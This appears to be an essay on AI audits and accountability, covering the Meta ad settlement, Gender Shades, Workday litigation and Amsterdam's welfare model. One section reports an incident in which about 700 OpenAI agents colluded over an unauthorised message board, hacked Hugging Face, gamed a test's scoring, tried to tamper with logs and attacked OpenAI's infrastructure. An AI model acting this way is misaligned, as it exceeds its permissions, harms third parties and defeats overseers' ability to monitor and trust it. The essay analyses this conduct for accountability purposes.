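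Most of the supporters have something to gain. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Both lead companies that signed the accord and would bear the cost of stricter rules. The accountancy firm EY could win some of the audit work. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), EY's advice for directors, recommends more active oversight by boards.

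Trump defended self-policing, arguing that frontier models are complex and hard for outsiders to examine, and said that agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused them. Catching those people does not address harm that a model causes when nobody is misusing it. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre, argued that the risks will fall only if developers face legal liability and regulation and stop racing each other.

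The accord's one real advantage over SB 315 is speed. If the companies keep their promise, they will have had auditors for a year before Illinois requires any, and both sides will have learned what access an audit needs. Some companies may prefer embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for long periods. These evaluators get much deeper access than other outsiders but are less independent. In their discussion of such evaluators, Goyal and colleagues cite a partnership that Anthropic announced with the consultancy Accenture in September.

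### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders a chance to examine a serious failure at a frontier developer soon after it happened, though no law required OpenAI to give them access. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 did not even require a report to the state. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents that broke in were taking a cybersecurity test.

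OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face. They published a 91-page report on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to its summary, reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

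Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days to investigate the seven agreed questions for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the records of about 1,200 agents. With at most 18 working days between the three of them, they would have had about seven minutes per agent if they had read one transcript for each and done nothing else.

The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the work to Sol, an OpenAI model. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Sol had taken part in the incident. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the analysis used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, about the price of a whole AAL-1 audit, and that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken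 their findings. Sol may have shared the agents' blind spots, and people who checked the passages it selected would not have seen the ones it left out.

#### What the investigators could establish

The investigators' evidence is strongest on what the agents did, because they worked from original records of the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In a post, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents worked together for days to get cheating past the test's scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs. Such attempts are a reason to want logs that neither the agents nor the company can alter, but the investigators had to use the records that OpenAI gave them.

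They could establish much less about causes. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query, so they could not repeat the behaviour under slightly different conditions to find out what set it off. They might also have published a substantially different account of events if the work had ended a visit earlier. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they received a much more complete dataset.

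The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. The remit also excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned remedies. Yet Jackson and Ford list several warnings that OpenAI had missed. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, another found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on 5 July set off a security response. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. According to Duball, the New York Times later reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. An auditor of the whole company would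 have asked why nobody acted on these signs.

The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is better than unexplained redactions because it comes from people who had seen the full text, but readers still have to trust their judgment of what was important.

The investigation doesn't fit any single assurance level. The investigators saw internal transcripts in more detail than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but they had less time and couldn't query the main model, which even AAL-1 allows. A single level would hide these differences, so a report on such an investigation should list access, time and scope separately.

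#### Speed, depth and who decides

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting respected researchers who were free to criticise the arrangement and did so. Jackson and Ford accept that the amount of material and the short time may have justified a narrow scope. A quick report was also useful because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release new models, and a slower inquiry might have come too late to influence them.

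METR allows for this in its proposal, suggesting that narrow early investigations could establish the basic facts before a full inquiry into root causes, which might take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators in the full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. They would need to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

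The harder problem is that OpenAI chose the investigators, the period they covered and what they saw. Cotra, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. This objection holds even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because the next company might invite nobody. From 2028, auditors under SB 315 will have a legal right to some of what OpenAI gave its investigators voluntarily. That right covers the materials needed to judge compliance with the Act, but it may not include running the model that caused the harm.

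## What follows when an audit finds a fault

An audit measures a system and reports a finding, such as an impact ratio of 0.6. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires that the organisation may face consequences, so someone with power over it has to act on the finding. Auditors seldom have that power. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could publish what OpenAI's agents had done, but they could not make OpenAI change anything.

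A finding can lead to a consequence by five main routes:

| Route | Who acts | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The press, customers and voters | The people affected cannot take their business elsewhere |
| Correction | The auditee | It may fix only the fault that the auditor tested for |
| Regulator's order | A public authority | The authority may not look for violations, or its penalties may be too small |
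| Court remedy | A judge, after someone sues | Cases take years, and the evidence may not exist |
| Withdrawal | Whoever controls the system | Whatever replaces the system may be no fairer |

Regulators have had mixed results so far. The fine on X led to a compliance plan, but New York City rarely enforced its hiring law, and the penalties in Illinois are small for the largest AI developers.

Most consequences of finding a fault help only people assessed afterwards. Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women for interviews. At the men's rate, it would have selected another 120 women. If the employer corrects the tool, later applicants benefit, but the employer doesn't have to reconsider the women already rejected unless a law or a court requires it.

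### Publicity and correction

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies when they published the results.

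All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
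| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Across all faces, the named companies' error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. They fell most for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst published results.

This is good evidence that publicity can work, though the comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, and they tested Kairos and Amazon only once, so those companies' programs may have been improving as well. IBM's new error rate was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

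A company could have tuned its program to the portraits, which it knew auditors had used. *Saving Face* (2020) found some evidence against this, since the companies that earlier audits had named also had smaller disparities on a different set of photographs. Amazon, too, had released a new version after auditors published its results. But Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task that auditors had publicly tested. Companies may therefore fix the tested task and leave similar faults elsewhere.

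Twitter used software to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. *Can AI be Auditable?* recounts that both outside researchers and Twitter's own team found that the software favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the bias and, rather than just releasing a new version, stopped using the software for most previews and showed the whole image. A bank that relies on a credit model has no such easy alternative. Publicity is also likely to have less effect on a benefits agency than on a software company, because claimants cannot switch to another agency.

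### The Meta settlement on housing advertisements

The most precise remedy came from a lawsuit the US Justice Department filed against Meta in June 2022, alleging that its advertising system discriminated in deciding which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. It was the federal government's first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The parties settled immediately, so no judge ruled on whether the system had discriminated. Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty the Act then allowed, and agreed to change, under court supervision, how it delivers these advertisements.

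An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides which members of it see the advertisement. Meta built a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that compares two figures for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the target audience over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the showings of this one advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

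variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women's eligible ratio is 50% and their delivery ratio is 40%, then men's are 50% and 60%, and the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta's software bids for each chance to show an advertisement, and VRS adjusts the bids to bring each group's delivery ratio closer to its eligible ratio.

In January 2023 the parties agreed on the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 5% or 10%. The targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 showings appear below, with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

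| Limit on variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

This comes close to a verifiable procedure. The parties fixed the criterion in advance, and the figures describe real advertisements. Guidehouse, a consultancy, recalculated the results that Meta reported every four months, and its figures for this period matched Meta's exactly. The Justice Department received the reports, and the court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide. Guidehouse was only partly independent because Meta proposed and paid it, though the department had to approve the choice.

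The evidence is weaker than the criterion. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse worked from totals supplied by Meta and placed no test advertisements. Guidehouse repeated the arithmetic and also created artificial data to examine how Meta sampled users and estimated their race. But if Meta had miscounted who saw the real advertisements, the recalculation would have reproduced the mistake.

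The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse up to December 2024. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, has no entries after January 2023, so the parties had apparently not asked the judge to settle any dispute by then. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets.

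### Testing the settlement from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying 36 pairs of advertisements. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same advertisement, shown for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They labelled one copy as a housing advertisement, which switches VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. Meta doesn't allow unlabelled housing advertisements, so they advertised other things, such as university courses, golf and a hair product.

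In all 18 pairs that measured race, half of the total, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS advertisements, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. The difference is still large enough to suggest that the system worked as the settlement required.

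The settlement covered only housing, but Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit advertisements (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product advertisement under each label. Without VRS, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The share was 43–44% with the housing label, near the estimated target of 42%, but still 55–60% with the job and credit labels. The test was small, with one advertisement repeated on three audiences. Even so, VRS did much less to correct the imbalance where Meta had adopted it voluntarily than where a court-approved target applied, although Meta describes the system as the same.

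### What the settlement left unmeasured

An advertisement can meet the 10% limit and still reach the two sexes very unequally. In the example above, women saw the advertisement two-thirds as often as men (0.40 ÷ 0.60), even though their eligible ratios were equal. In hiring, an impact ratio of 0.67 would be well below the four-fifths guideline.

The variance also counts how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. If Meta showed a housing advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each account for half the showings. If the eligible audience were also split evenly between men and women, the variance would be zero, even though 100 men and only one woman had seen the advertisement.

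The targets count every advertisement above the minimum size equally, whether it has 1,000 showings or a million. Up to 19% of the larger advertisements may exceed the 10% limit for race. To estimate what share of showings these could account for if they were the biggest ones, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political advertisements from 2024 as a stand-in and found that the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. They say the targets would allow Meta to exempt its biggest advertisers, but don't claim that it did. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that met the limit with the sizes of those that did not.

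A platform can also reduce a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group. In the paired tests, VRS reduced an advertisement's reach by an average of 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The reports to Guidehouse contained no information about costs.

The government's complaint also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that they also don't cover groups defined by both, such as Black women. None of the figures measure whether more people found a home.

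### Evidence obtained through litigation

In the Meta case, the government already had the results of a federal investigation. Private plaintiffs usually start with much less, but a court can order a company to hand over records that an uninvited auditor could not get. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, is testing how far this helps job applicants who allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability.

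The judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers reported in June (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. If she agrees, they would have to sue individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

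Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that each employer decides which features to switch on, and that recruiters, not Workday, reject applicants. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the company handed over contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge has not ruled on Workday's arguments.

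A court can order a company to produce its records but cannot recover details that nobody recorded. If Workday is right about the data, the case is an example of this limit on compulsory access. A log of which features processed each application would settle who belongs in the group. New York's bias audits would not supply the missing age data, because they cover only sex and race.

Another of Workday's arguments seems weak. The company points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that did not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. Comparing age groups would be more useful. Suppose employers without the features interviewed 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with them interviewed 10% and 6%. Most applicants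 in every group would still report rejection or silence, but older applicants would have done much worse where employers used the features. Even then, the comparison would need to account for differences between the employers and their applicants.

### Amsterdam withdraws its welfare model

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot, without a court ordering it to. The model selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, the city trained the model on historical data, the model used 15 pieces of information about an application, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

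The city tested the model for bias before using it on new applications. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical commentary, reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. The developers corrected this by reweighting the data, which makes some past cases count for more in training. If the records contained too few harmless applications from migrants, for example, the developers could make each one count twice. The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents people on benefits. The council identified variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023.

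In its register entry for the pilot, the city listed equal treatment as an advantage of the model and cited its own analysis of bias by age, country of birth and nationality. But the corrected model later proved biased in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker. A correction based on past applicants may not suit new ones, so a model that passes a test before release still needs testing in use.

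People involved in the project judged the pilot more favourably. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the results were positive on the chosen measures, and the decision to stop came from the city council, which shared the Participatieraad's concerns about bias and personal data. The consultant who managed the pilot also believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. These accounts are compatible with the bias that appeared in the pilot if the chosen measures didn't include it or gave it little weight. Some objections went beyond the test results. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, was shocked to learn that it planned to have an algorithm assess every application.

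Withdrawing the model protected later applicants from it, but they may not be treated more fairly as a result. Caseworkers still have to decide whom to investigate, and their decisions could be biased too. The city would need to measure those decisions in the same way to know whether applicants were better off.

### Audit washing

Critics argue that audits can do harm by making a faulty system look legitimate, which they call "audit washing" by analogy with greenwashing. Goodman and Trehu set out the concern in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). The argument depends on three claims: a faulty system can pass an audit, people take the pass as approval of the whole system, and this reassurance stops people from correcting or withdrawing the system.

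There is plenty of evidence that faulty systems can pass audits. One of New York's bias audits used scores from a random-number function, and a housing advertisement can meet Meta's limit even if women see it two-thirds as often as men.

The evidence that people read too much into a passed audit is less direct, because it shows how sponsors describe audits rather than what the public concludes from them. Vendors encourage such readings, as some did with their New York bias audits, and officials can do the same. When the Justice Department announced the targets for Meta, a senior official promised to ensure that VRS "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements", although the targets allowed nearly a fifth of the larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race.

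The claim that reassuring audits keep faulty systems in use has the least support, because it depends on what would have happened without the audit. *Saving Face* is consistent with the claim, since companies may have concentrated on the tested task and neglected others. But systems can also stay in use without any audit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In Amsterdam, the council ended the project despite favourable results on the city's chosen measures.

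Defenders of audits reply that the problem is weak audits, and that having none would leave faults undiscovered. This argument is convincing for audits that can reach a negative verdict, such as the yearly audits of online platforms in the EU, most of which ended in a negative overall opinion in 2025. It is much less convincing where the audited organization chooses the scope and no tool ever fails. Even a sound audit can mislead if the organization can advertise the verdict without its limits. A regulator could require companies to publish the verdict and its limits together. Meta would then have to state, next to the 85.5% for race, that the figure counts advertisements instead of people and leaves out disability, religion and national origin.
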